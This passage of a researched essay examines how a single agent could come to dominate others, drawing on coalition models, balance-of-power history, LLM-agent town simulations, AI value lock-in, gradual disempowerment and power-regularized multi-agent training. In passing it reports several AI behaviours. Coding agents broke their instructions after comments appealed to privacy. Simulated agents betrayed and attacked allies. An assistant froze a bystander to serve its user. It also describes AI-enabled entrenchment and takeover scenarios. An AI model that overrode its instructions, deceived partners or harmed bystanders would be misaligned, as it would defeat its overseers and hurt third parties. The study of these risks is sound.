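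Three equal shares are less stable, because two of the agents can rob the third and end up with half each, after which neither can rob the other. Jordan proves that, in the stable outcomes of this game, each agent has nothing, all of the wealth, or a share reached by halving it repeatedly (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on).

The lake's income shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent don't fit this pattern. If income were power, North, East and South could take West's share and end up with 50, 25 and 25 percent. East and South could then hold North in check, but only after helping to take everything from West. In a stable outcome, either one agent has everything or no agent has more than all the others combined. Real fights cause losses and have uncertain outcomes, so shares are unlikely to settle at exact halves and quarters.

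### Groups that keep would-be leaders down

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described a more peaceful kind of alliance in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). He concluded from accounts of foraging bands and other small societies that their members deliberately prevent anyone from dominating them. They gossip about a would-be leader, ridicule him and ignore his orders, and if that fails, they may drive him out or kill him. Boehm called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy* because the ordinary members jointly dominate whoever tries to rule them.

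Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, modelled how such an alliance could arise without anyone planning it. Individuals have fighting abilities drawn at random between 0 and 10 and get into conflicts in pairs. Others may notice and join either side. A side with n members and an average ability of s̄ has a strength of

S = s̄ × n²

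and wins with a probability equal to its strength divided by the two sides' total. Numbers therefore count for more than individual ability. Three fighters with an ability of 3 have a strength of 27 and beat one with an ability of 10 in 73 percent of fights. If abilities merely added up, the three would win only 47 percent.

Each individual also has an attitude towards every other, which determines how likely it is to help them. Everyone starts indifferent. Winning a fight together raises the attitude by 1, losing together raises it by 0.5, and fighting on opposite sides lowers it by 0.5. Attitudes gradually fade towards indifference.

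With the default settings, an indifferent bystander joins a conflict about 5 percent of the time, so a conflict attracts an average of 0.4 helpers in a group of 10 and 0.9 in a group of 20. Attitudes fade, so alliances form only if individuals fight side by side often enough to renew those attitudes. Gavrilets and colleagues found that small increases in group size, awareness of conflicts, readiness to join them or length of memory could suddenly take a group from having no alliances to having at least one very strong alliance.

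Alliances alone don't produce equality. Members of the same alliance do about equally well whatever their fighting ability, but some alliances can do much better than others. Equality across the whole group emerged when newcomers also inherited the attitudes of a parent or role model. Larger alliances then won more conflicts, their members gained more followers, and within several generations one alliance could include everybody.

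Even this alliance didn't always last. In some runs it broke up soon after taking in the last outsider, because its members then had only each other to fight. By the researchers' approximation, the alliance is stable only if the four changes in attitude average above zero and don't differ too much. The default values average 0.125. If losing together lowered attitudes by 0.5 instead of raising them, the average would be −0.125 and the alliance wouldn't be stable.

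The individuals in this model don't consider whether they are likely to win, and Gavrilets and colleagues warn against applying it directly to people today. They suggest that hierarchy returned with the first states because control over weapons, food and information came to matter more than numbers. *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* (2017) presents a different model that also shifts suddenly to equality. It criticises the earlier model for lacking an explicit link to the development of language, which may have helped people organise against a bully.

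### Simulated power politics

Political scientists have also simulated whole systems of states. In 1977, Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built a model in which nearly a hundred states on an imaginary map of hexagons could arm, ally and conquer their neighbours. Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll developed the model further in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990). The number of states usually fell as the simulations ran, and one state often ended up with the whole map. States that pursued power and formed alliances against threats didn't reliably produce a lasting balance.

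Much depends on the losses a state takes in winning a war. Suppose that armies are states' only resource and that battles follow the same square law as fights in the model of Gavrilets and colleagues. An army of size A that destroys one of size D then has √(A² − D²) left. With 5 units against 4, the winner keeps 3, so it gains only if it can take over more than half of what the loser had. With 13 against 5, it keeps 12 and needs to take over only more than a fifth. As its lead grows, the winner loses less relative to what it can take over, so the largest state gets increasing returns from conquest.

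In a 1994 study, Cusack and Stoll found that more states survived under *collective security*, a rule requiring states to help whoever is attacked. States following this rule don't have to guess who will dominate later, but they have to help a victim even when its defeat wouldn't harm them.

In Robert Axelrod's *tribute model* (1995), actors cannot conquer each other. Ten actors sit in a circle, and each starts with between 300 and 500 units of wealth. An actor can demand up to 250 units from another, which either pays or fights. In a fight, each side destroys an amount of the other's wealth equal to a quarter of its own. A target with at least 250 units therefore prefers to pay only if the attackers together have more than 1,000, so at the start no actor can extract a full payment without allies.

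In Axelrod's model, actors became more committed to each other when one paid the other tribute or they fought on the same side, and less committed when they fought on opposite sides. Groups that regularly fought together formed, although Axelrod had not built them into the rules. But the histories varied widely, and an actor's initial wealth didn't predict its success. Even the strongest actor could ruin itself when weaker allies drew it into their fights. An actor that lost everything could still recover, because each actor received new income every year.

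### Did states balance in history?

According to *balance-of-power theory* in international relations, no state comes to dominate a system of several states, because the others see the threat and combine against it. Scholars developed the theory from modern European history, so that history can't show that the theory applies elsewhere, as Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) point out in *The Balance of Power in World History*.

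*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) compared eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years, mostly from outside modern Europe. The cases included Assyria, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, and ancient India and China. The results contradicted the idea that systems generally tend towards balance. In some systems several great powers coexisted for long periods, while in others one state conquered or overshadowed the rest.

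Ancient China is one of the clearest cases of weaker states failing to hold a stronger one in check. By the third century BCE, seven major states remained, and the other six had reason to fear Qin. They formed several alliances against it, but Qin broke these up by making separate deals and bribing officials. Between 230 and 221 BCE, it conquered the six one after another. The Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, so a state that overcomes its rivals doesn't necessarily stay in power.

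Where balance did last, it was often partly for reasons that didn't require weaker states to recognise a threat and act together. Wohlforth and colleagues found that new states sometimes entered a system and made it harder to dominate, and that some conquerors lacked the administration to hold and use what they had won.

States may still try to balance against a stronger state, despite these findings. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a political scientist's summary of his own review of four books, concludes that the strong versions of the theory don't fit the evidence. A weaker version might fit if it separates what states attempt from what happens to the system as a whole. A forecast that others will resist a leading agent is therefore easier to defend than a forecast that they will succeed.

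### A town of language models

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let AI agents choose between cooperation and violence. In the main experiments, 25 agents built on GPT-4o lived in a town with three factories. Each agent started with about eight units of cash and needed about one a day to survive. Agents could work, send messages, give each other cash, attack, propose factory mergers or pay to bring a new resident into the town.

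The researchers gave agents a short instruction that promoted or rejected one of ten broad human values. The population collapsed quickly when all agents rejected benevolence or security, and stayed low when they all valued power or excitement. Agents who rejected tradition brought in many newcomers early on, and the population grew briefly before levelling off.

Zhang and colleagues then gave an instruction about benevolence, tradition or power to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the agents. They ran each setting three times, starting with 15 agents each time. The average population rose as more agents valued benevolence or rejected tradition, and fell as more rejected benevolence or valued power.

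The changes were often abrupt. The average population was nearly twice as high when all agents valued benevolence as when 75 percent did. But three runs per setting are too few to locate the tipping points precisely. The main text places the tipping point for rejecting benevolence at about 25 percent, while the appendix describes abrupt changes in the benevolence results at about 50 percent.

Removing the desire for power didn't make the town safe either. Zhang and colleagues estimated the gap between the population at which the town tended to settle and the lower level at which it began to die out. The gap was 19 residents with no instruction, 11.2 when half of the agents rejected power, and 5.4 when half rejected benevolence. In the example they discuss, agents who rejected power insisted on equality so strongly that they had little incentive to expand the town.

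The experiment says little about whether weak agents can restrain a strong one. By the published rule, an attack succeeds with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(attacker's cash − target's cash)))

An attack has a 50 percent chance of success if the attacker and target have equal cash, and a 95 percent chance if the attacker has 3 units more. If the attack succeeds, the attacker takes everything the target has and the target dies. A failed attack has no effect. Only the two agents' own cash counts, so allies can't add their strength in an attack or a defence. If the attacker is 3 units ahead, a friend can lower the chance of success from 95 to 50 percent by giving the target 3 units in advance, but this makes the friend an easier target.

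An attacker also risks nothing under these rules, so an agent that doesn't care about others has every reason to attack daily. This may explain much of the collapse. The agents began with nearly equal wealth, so there was no strong agent to restrain at the start. The results are better evidence that a community may need its members to restrain themselves when its rules don't punish aggression than evidence about whether weaker agents can hold a stronger one in check.

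Agents formed and betrayed alliances. In one run where the agents rejected benevolence, one agent gave another a unit of cash to strengthen their alliance. It later proposed a merger to secure their future, and attacked the same day with the message "Sorry, it's just business." Such betrayals were more common the more agents valued power.

### Why balancing fails

Even when a coalition would be strong enough, each member may prefer to let the others do the work. Suppose North is about to seize the sluice, and any one of n other countries could stop it. Stopping North is worth 10 to each of them but costs 4 to whoever acts. If each country stays out with probability q, it is indifferent between acting and waiting when

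10 × qⁿ⁻¹ = 4

With two countries, each has a 40 percent chance of not acting (q = 0.4), so the chance that neither acts is 16 percent. With ten, q rises to about 0.9 and the chance that nobody acts rises to 36 percent. Adding potential defenders can therefore make a successful defence less likely, unless they agree in advance on who will act.

The others may also notice the threat too late. Suppose North has 40 percent of all power and grows by 10 percent a year, while the rest grow by 2 percent. North will have more power than all the others combined in a little over five years. If North instead doubles its power every year, this will take about seven months. An alliance that takes two years to negotiate would be in time in the first case but not in the second. If North hides its growth, the others have even less time to respond.

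A strong agent can also pay others to stand aside. Suppose North has 10 boats and East, South and West have 3, 4 and 5. North only has to pay West to stay out of the fight, because East and South have 7 boats between them. After defeating them, North could turn on West, which would have no allies left, so a far-sighted West should refuse. But a government that expects to lose office next year may well take the money, and so might an official who can leave the country.

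The failures that are hardest to prevent occur when a partner can't credibly promise not to turn on its allies after winning. Suppose West has 8 boats instead of 5. East, South and West together could still defeat North, but West would then outweigh its two allies by 8 to 7 and could expel them both, so East and South have no reason to help. By Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's rule, North, West and East expel South instead. North and West each need a third member to keep the other in check, and East is the weaker candidate.

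Enforceable promises would help in this case, because West could commit not to turn on East and South. But they could also do harm. In the original trio of 3, 4 and 5, East and South refuse to expel West only because East can't trust South afterwards. With a binding agreement, they could expel West safely, and East's share would rise from a quarter to three sevenths. Similarly, North, which has 10 boats, could offer one country a permanent place as its junior partner and rule with it over the other two. Whether enforceable promises protect weaker agents therefore depends on which promises the enforcer upholds.

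## Can a leading agent make its values permanent?

An agent's lead and its values can each last without the other. Suppose North wins control of the sluice and keeps it for a century. North's grandchildren might still come to prefer East's nature reserve to heavy fishing, and use the sluice to create one. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by William MacAskill, gives the example of the American founders, who wrote some of their liberal values into a constitution. Those values have survived in recognisable form for more than 250 years, long after the founders died.

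In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) call a feature of the future *locked in* once a wide range of possible outcomes has shrunk to a much narrower one. Values are locked in worldwide when all powerful actors hold values from a small set and are very unlikely ever to adopt others. The definition therefore also covers a ruler who could adopt other values but never will.

### Four routes that have leaked

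A leading agent can try to make its values permanent by writing them into the rules, choosing its successors, removing its rivals or shaping what others learn. But rules last only as long as someone enforces them. Acemoglu and Robinson note in *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* that less-developed countries often change their constitutions and alternate between democracy and dictatorship.

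A leading agent's successors may not share its values. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass a few years later. Eliminating rivals can have a more lasting effect. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But this didn't protect the Church from Protestantism, which later spread with the help of the printing press. A ruler who controls the schools also competes with families to shape children's values, and a minority may try harder to pass on its values as it shrinks.

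### Losing office without losing power

A group can also lose its formal power and still get what it wants. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model a society with a small elite and many more citizens. The elite wants rules that hold wages down, and the citizens want competitive wages. In each period, the group with more power sets the economic rules and decides whether the next period will be democratic.

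Democracy gives the citizens formal power. Members of the elite can buy informal power, for example by bribing officials, capturing parties or paying armed gangs. If each member spends θ, and each unit of money buys φ units of power, the elite prevails when

φMθ ≥ ω + η

Here ω is the citizens' ability to organise, which varies unpredictably, and η is the extra power they have in a democracy. Citizens could spend money too, but each would gain too little from winning to find it worthwhile.

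Each member of the elite keeps spending until one more unit of money brings one unit of expected benefit. This benefit depends on what the elite would gain by winning, which is the same in both regimes, and on its net advantage, φMθ − η. The members therefore spend enough to give the elite the same net advantage in both regimes, which requires each of them to spend η/(φM) more in a democracy. For example, with an elite of four families, φ = 1 and η = 2, if each family spends 3 without democracy, it spends 3.5 with it. Total spending rises from 12 to 14, and this increase offsets the citizens' extra power, so the elite is equally likely to win in both regimes.

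Making democracy somewhat stronger can make it less frequent. If η rises to 4, each family has to spend an extra 1 in every democratic period instead of 0.5. This gives the families more reason to prevent democracy, so they spend enough to win more often. If η is large enough, however, fighting may no longer be worthwhile for them, and democracy can become permanent. Whether it does may depend on what people expect.

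The elite fully makes up for its loss only if money buys as much informal power in a democracy as elsewhere and each extra unit of power costs the same. Otherwise, it may make up for only part of the loss. In another version of the model, overthrowing democracy is harder for the elite than influencing economic rules. Democracy can then survive for a long time while the elite gets its preferred rules even more often than it would without democracy.

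Acemoglu and Robinson's main example is the American South. After the Civil War, former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept the plantation system and its low wages through violence, disenfranchisement and laws that made it hard for workers to leave. The region stayed relatively poor until the mid-twentieth century. Democratisation did bring important policy changes in Britain. Studies comparing many countries disagree about how much democracy matters. In their model, reforms work better if they also make informal power harder to gain or reduce what the elite can gain from controlling the rules.

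The model explains how a group's interests can survive a change of regime, but it assumes that those interests never change. Under its main assumptions, the elite also sometimes loses, so it is never permanently safe.

### How advanced AI could remove the leaks

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make much longer entrenchment feasible. Their argument has four premises.

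An institution could store its values exactly by storing a mind that holds them, either a copy of a person's mind or a newly designed AI. Writing preserves few details, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined, but a stored mind could answer such questions. Extra copies would protect it from damage. If each copy of a digit has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three copies is wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority vote of nine is wrong about once in 80 million. Keeping the copies in different parts of the world would also protect against a local disaster.

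The institution could also delegate to loyal AI systems. Rulers today depend on soldiers and officials, who have aims of their own. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give advanced AI a chosen set of goals, but this problem would be easier for a dominant institution. Human-level AI would be enough, and with no rivals to hurry it, the institution could test its systems slowly and at great expense.

These systems would have to keep their values while learning about a changing world. Before a difficult decision, the institution could restart several copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different order and compare their answers. It could also frequently reset the systems that do its daily work. If an argument kept changing their values, the institution could forbid it, even if that meant giving up philosophy.

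Finally, a dominant institution might be able to prevent anyone else from interfering. It could watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think alien civilisations are the most likely threat to it, apart from the eventual end of usable resources.

They are more confident about storing values and preventing interference than about ensuring loyalty and preventing drift. They argue that making values permanent is feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have already agreed to set up an institution to do it. How a single agent could reach that position is a separate question.

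MacAskill builds on their argument, so his essay isn't independent support, but he adds reasons to expect that someone would try to make values permanent. Leaders who never age would benefit personally from staying in power. They could design citizens who sincerely support the regime, which would make surveillance unnecessary. Believers could alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their beliefs. Values might also last without any dominant agent. If star systems turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

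A ruler wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. Ten secure years might be enough to prepare for the next 20, and those 20 for the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the ruler can keep power permanently depends on how quickly the risk of losing it falls. If the risk stays at 10 percent per period, the ruler has a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total more than 10,000 years, but will eventually lose power. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves each period, the ruler has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power.

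### What could still undo it

Historical evidence is mixed on how much a ruler would gain by not dying. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Ending ageing might therefore do more to preserve a regime's values than to keep its ruler in office.

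Comparing copies removes random errors, but not a flaw that all the copies share. If the original values are unclear about a new situation, every copy may misread them in the same way.

Delegates may also be disloyal. The coding agents that broke their instructions when comments appealed to privacy are a small example. If developers never solve this problem, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI systems with other goals to end up in charge. The ruler's values would then be lost, though those of the AI systems might last.

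New technology has often changed which values do well. Farming, for example, let people live in larger groups and favoured hierarchy. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that this might stop, either because a coalition that is far enough ahead can survive almost any invention or because there may eventually be nothing important left to invent. Nobody knows when important inventions will run out. Until they do, a ruler who bans research to avoid surprises gives an advantage to any rival who continues it.

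Outsiders have ended many regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years. Japan had almost completely given up guns but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Permanence is therefore much more plausible for an agent with no serious rivals than for one that is merely ahead. Several powers might still entrench a joint arrangement, for instance by building AI systems that enforce a treaty and that each side can inspect.

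### Beliefs that nobody chose to lock in

A society can also get stuck with the same values even if no leader wants this. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study the feedback loop in which language models learn from people and people learn from the models.

In their model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps getting new, imprecise measurements. The AI combines its own evidence with what people say they believe and tells them the result. People take this for independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI, where 1 means as much trust as in oneself. A round trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of an old belief by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The group locks in an error when

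(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Above the threshold, old beliefs gain weight exponentially, so new measurements carry too little weight to correct them. The group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong number. At or below the threshold, its members' estimates converge to the true value.

With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 on both sides is enough for the group to lock in an error. But an AI that learns from more people may well give each of them less weight, as Qiu and colleagues note people tend to do in larger groups. If the AI's trust in all the people adds up to 1, the group locks in an error only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The result also concerns a question with a true answer, so it doesn't directly cover values.

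Qiu and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people discussing four contested topics from an online forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On every topic, the group converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. The convergence may partly reflect the model's own tendencies, because the same model simulated both the agents and the authority, and the instructions presented the authority as an expert. The agents also received no new evidence about the topics.

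The third test used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. This variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at each of three model updates. Some other measures gave weaker results, particularly for the last GPT-3.5 update. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

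Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the same dates. Users may also ask about a narrower range of subjects without their beliefs becoming more alike.

### Losing influence to nobody in particular

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose nearly all influence without any AI seeking power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people. In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. A government would have less reason to listen to its citizens if its tax revenue came from AI profits instead of their work.

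Once AI can do most work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. The winners can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. People might stay rich while directing an ever smaller part of the economy. In a worse case, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

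Human values could stop affecting the outcome even if no single agent dominated. For example, if 1,000 AI systems had equal influence and people had none, the effective number of agents would be 1,000.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system faithfully serve its owner isn't enough to keep people safe. Owners might be able to protect themselves by copying whatever works for others, but those who supervise their AI closely would be less competitive, as Dai argued in the debate over strategy-stealing.

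People might also notice what is happening and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised resistance, social conflict and the way people interpret events. Just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank, the expectation of advanced AI could set off major conflicts before the technology has had its full effect. Trends might then split, reverse or change abruptly.

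Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. People would need the state to protect their economic position while companies used their growing wealth to influence it. Strikes would also lose their force if AI could do the strikers' work. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but resistance can fail, as many alliances against a rising power have. Still, Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that people would find it hard to recover their position than that they could never recover it.

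### How many value systems should hold power?

If some values do become permanent, it matters how many different values the powerful hold at the time. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates what the world gains and loses as this number grows. It assumes that the moral view its author would endorse on reflection is correct.

In the paper's first model, most powerholders care little about distant galaxies. A few, the "bodhisattvas", would use them in the morally best way, and "rivals" would use them in some incompatible way. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves a fraction B/(B + R) of its potential value. The table assumes that one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The last column adds "destroyers", who make up one in a million people and any one of whom would reduce the value to zero.

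| Powerholders | Expected value | Expected value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |

Having more powerholders helps at first because a small group probably contains no bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough that it probably contains one, adding more people mainly increases the risk of including a destroyer. Forethought gives this risk less weight because it thinks one person is unlikely ever to be able to do that much damage.

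Having more powerholders also makes it easier to fund things that everyone values a little. If each powerholder values spending on a shared good only a thousandth as much as spending on their own projects, a joint contribution is worthwhile only when at least 1,000 of them take part. Disagreement may also improve people's thinking. A lone dictator might hear only flattery, but most of this problem would disappear with ten to 100 powerholders who argue as equals.

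Forethought's overall estimate is between 10,000 and a million powerholders, but this depends heavily on guesses about how common each type is. The estimate leaves out fairness and the kind of person who tends to seize power, and Forethought thinks the best number is probably higher. It also assumes powerholders differ as much as people chosen at random. Members of a group that seizes power together are likely to be much more alike, so even 10,000 of them might represent only a few value systems.

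## Which structural conditions keep one agent from dominating?

An agent can come to dominate in several ways, and a condition that blocks one may not block the others. The table lists five of these ways and a condition that would block each.

| Route to dominance | Condition that blocks it | Support | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central position | Every agent's centrality is below 1/3, so nobody can have more than half of the influence | Proof in the DeGroot-Friedkin model | Groups lose accuracy when experts count for no more than others |
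| Better bargains | Everyone has a good outside option and an equally able negotiator | Nash's rule, and Anthropic's market, where people with the weaker model did worse | Someone has to pay for alternatives that may never be used, such as North's railway |
| Compounding growth | Redistribution is at least as strong as the advantage that wealth brings | Formula and simulations for the yard-sale model | A permanent tax, which may discourage saving |
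| Superior coordination | The other agents are stronger together and can trust each other after they win | Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's coalition model | The winners may expel the strong agent and keep everything |
| Control of the rules | Money buys little informal power, and controlling the rules brings little gain | Acemoglu and Robinson's model of elites | A government with less scope to do harm also has less scope to do good |

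Most of this support comes from mathematical models, each of which covers only one or two of the routes. If the other lake countries stopped listening to North, North could still use its wealth to get better terms or to pay others to stand aside. Researchers have used some of these conditions to design networks, training methods, assistants and markets.

### Weakening a hub

In the DeGroot-Friedkin model, the hub of a star network ends up with all the influence, because everyone else listens only to the hub. *Modification of Social Dominance in Social Networks* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding any link between two outer agents prevents the hub from holding all the influence, and that strong enough links give another agent the most influence.

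Suppose North is the hub and divides its attention equally among East, South and West. East and South then start listening to each other, and each gives the other a fraction b of the attention that it used to give North. If North's centrality is γ, East and South each have a centrality of

γ / (3 × (1 − b))

They overtake North once b exceeds 2/3. The long-run shares of influence follow from the centralities, as they did for the original lake committee.

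| Attention East and South give each other | North's share | East's and South's shares | West's share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% each | 0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 90% | 3% each | 3% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 75% | 9% each | 7% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 49% | 21% each | 9% | 3.0 |
| 67% | 31% | 31% each | 8% | 3.4 |
| 80% | 17% | 39% each | 5% | 3.0 |

Even a weak link between East and South takes a tenth of the influence from North. But if they listen to each other too much, they become a dominant pair, and West has less influence than it does with a moderate link.

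For South to overtake North, South and East must listen to each other. South must give East more attention than North gives to everyone except those two, which here means more than a third. Listening to East helps South because it takes attention away from North, and East passes some of that attention back to South. In one of the simulations by Ye and colleagues, this threshold was 50 percent. When one outer agent gave its partner 49 percent of its attention, it couldn't overtake the hub however closely the partner listened to it. At 55 percent it could, but only if the partner gave it more than 93 percent in return.

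A newcomer can also break up a star by linking to one of the outer agents. If the hub gives that agent a fraction c of its attention, the agent overtakes the hub once it gives more than 1 − c of its own attention to the newcomer. When c is 0.3, the agent overtakes the hub above 70 percent, and the newcomer does too at 77 percent. The threshold falls as c rises, so the newcomer does best by linking to the agent the hub listens to most. Linking to the hub leaves the network a star.

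Ye and colleagues call the newcomer an "attacker". The name fits because the same links would let an outsider gain influence over a group that did not want to replace its hub. More links may also help a manipulated value spread. In *ValueFlow*, the effects of altering one agent's values spread further when the agents were connected in a mesh than in a star.

The hub could also respond, although the theorems assume that it doesn't. If North stopped listening to East and South, they would eventually lose all their influence, no matter how closely they listened to each other. West would then be as central as North.

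### Training agents to depend less on each other

Developers can train AI agents to avoid giving others too much power over them. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, were mainly concerned with teams whose members share a goal. Such a team may work fastest as an assembly line, but then any member who fails or turns hostile can stop production. Li and Dennis measure the power of agent j over agent i by how much j could cost i in a single step:

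power of j over i = (i's expected reward if everyone acts as usual) − (i's expected reward if j does its worst to i for one step)

After that step, j returns to its usual behaviour. Each agent learns to maximise

task reward − λ × (the others' power over it)

added up over time, where λ determines how much reward the agent will give up for independence.

For example, East might earn 3 million by shipping goods through West's sluice or 2 million by using its own canal. West could reduce the 3 million to nothing by closing the sluice, so its power over East is 3 if East relies on the sluice and 0 if East uses the canal. The sluice is worth 3 − 3λ to East and the canal is worth 2, so East prefers the canal when λ is above 1/3.

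The penalty has to apply in every situation, including those that arise only after an agent has misbehaved. Otherwise, agents would prepare for one betrayal and then go back to trusting the traitor.

The usual proof that a game has an equilibrium doesn't work here, because the penalty depends on the players' strategies as well as on what happens. So Li and Dennis construct a second game in which, with probability λ, an adversary takes over one of an agent's partners for one step at a random time. In the example, the sluice would then be worth 3 × (1 − λ) to East, the same as before. Nash's theorem guarantees that the second game has an equilibrium, and Li and Dennis show that this equilibrium corresponds to one in the original game. The agents can therefore all balance reward against independence at the same time, but they needn't have equal power.

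In the main experiments, two simulated cooks made soup. Both could reach a pot in the middle of the kitchen, and each had a private pot further away. They could make nine soups if one cook used the middle pot and the other used a private one, but the cook using the private pot could ruin the soup in the middle pot by adding a wrong ingredient. If both used their private pots, they could make eight soups.

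With λ at 0.25, the more successful of two training methods reduced the task reward by 10 percent and the cooks' combined power over each other by about 60 percent. In another version, the ingredients were chemicals, and a wrong mixture caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. The same method again reduced the reward by about 10 percent, and it reduced each agent's power over the other from more than 100,000 to less than 140.

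This penalty is a good way to protect a team from a single failure, but it doesn't necessarily prevent dominance. When there are more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power that the others have over each agent. East would get the same penalty if three neighbours each had a power of 2 over it as if North had a power of 6 and the other two had none. The penalty also gives North no reason to limit its power over East. And if North had already left East so badly off that nothing North did could make a difference to East, North's measured power over East would be zero.

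The cooks also shared a single reward, so the experiments don't show how the method works among agents with different values, though Li and Dennis's theorem covers such agents.

*The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) extends the measure to messages, defining it as how much an agent would lose if it received the worst possible message. In one test, three predators searched a small grid for prey. Predators trained without the penalty always succeeded as a cooperative team, but only 84 percent of the time when they couldn't communicate, and never in a competitive setting with communication. Predators trained with the penalty succeeded every time in all three settings.

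In a second game, two agents had to open their doors, and a message told one of them whether it could trust the other. Agents trained with the penalty relied less on the message and took three steps instead of two, which halved their reward. When the messages were misleading, these agents earned about 0.50, compared with 0.37 for agents trained without the penalty. Piazza and colleagues note that adding up individuals' power may understate a coalition's power, and leave this problem to future work.

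### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI assistant that gives its user more control may leave other people with less. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved to a new square when reached. The assistant could move boxes that stood in someone's way.

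They measured each person's *empowerment*, which is how much information the person's next three actions carry about the state that follows. If the same thing happens whatever the bystander does, the bystander has no empowerment. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random, in 100 generated layouts per row.

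| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

By the paper's definition, any decrease counts, however small. An assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander could therefore cause a decrease in about half of the layouts, so most of these figures are weak evidence of harm. The 96 percent figure is much stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

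The comparison with a random assistant also affects what counts as harm. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant left the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. This counts as harm because a random assistant might have moved the box by accident, even though the bystander was no worse off than before.

Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so people who pay for their own assistant would have a reason to choose one that ignores bystanders. Maximising the sum also doesn't favour an equal distribution, since 10 units for the user and none for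 the bystander give the same total as 5 each.

### A measure that favours an even spread

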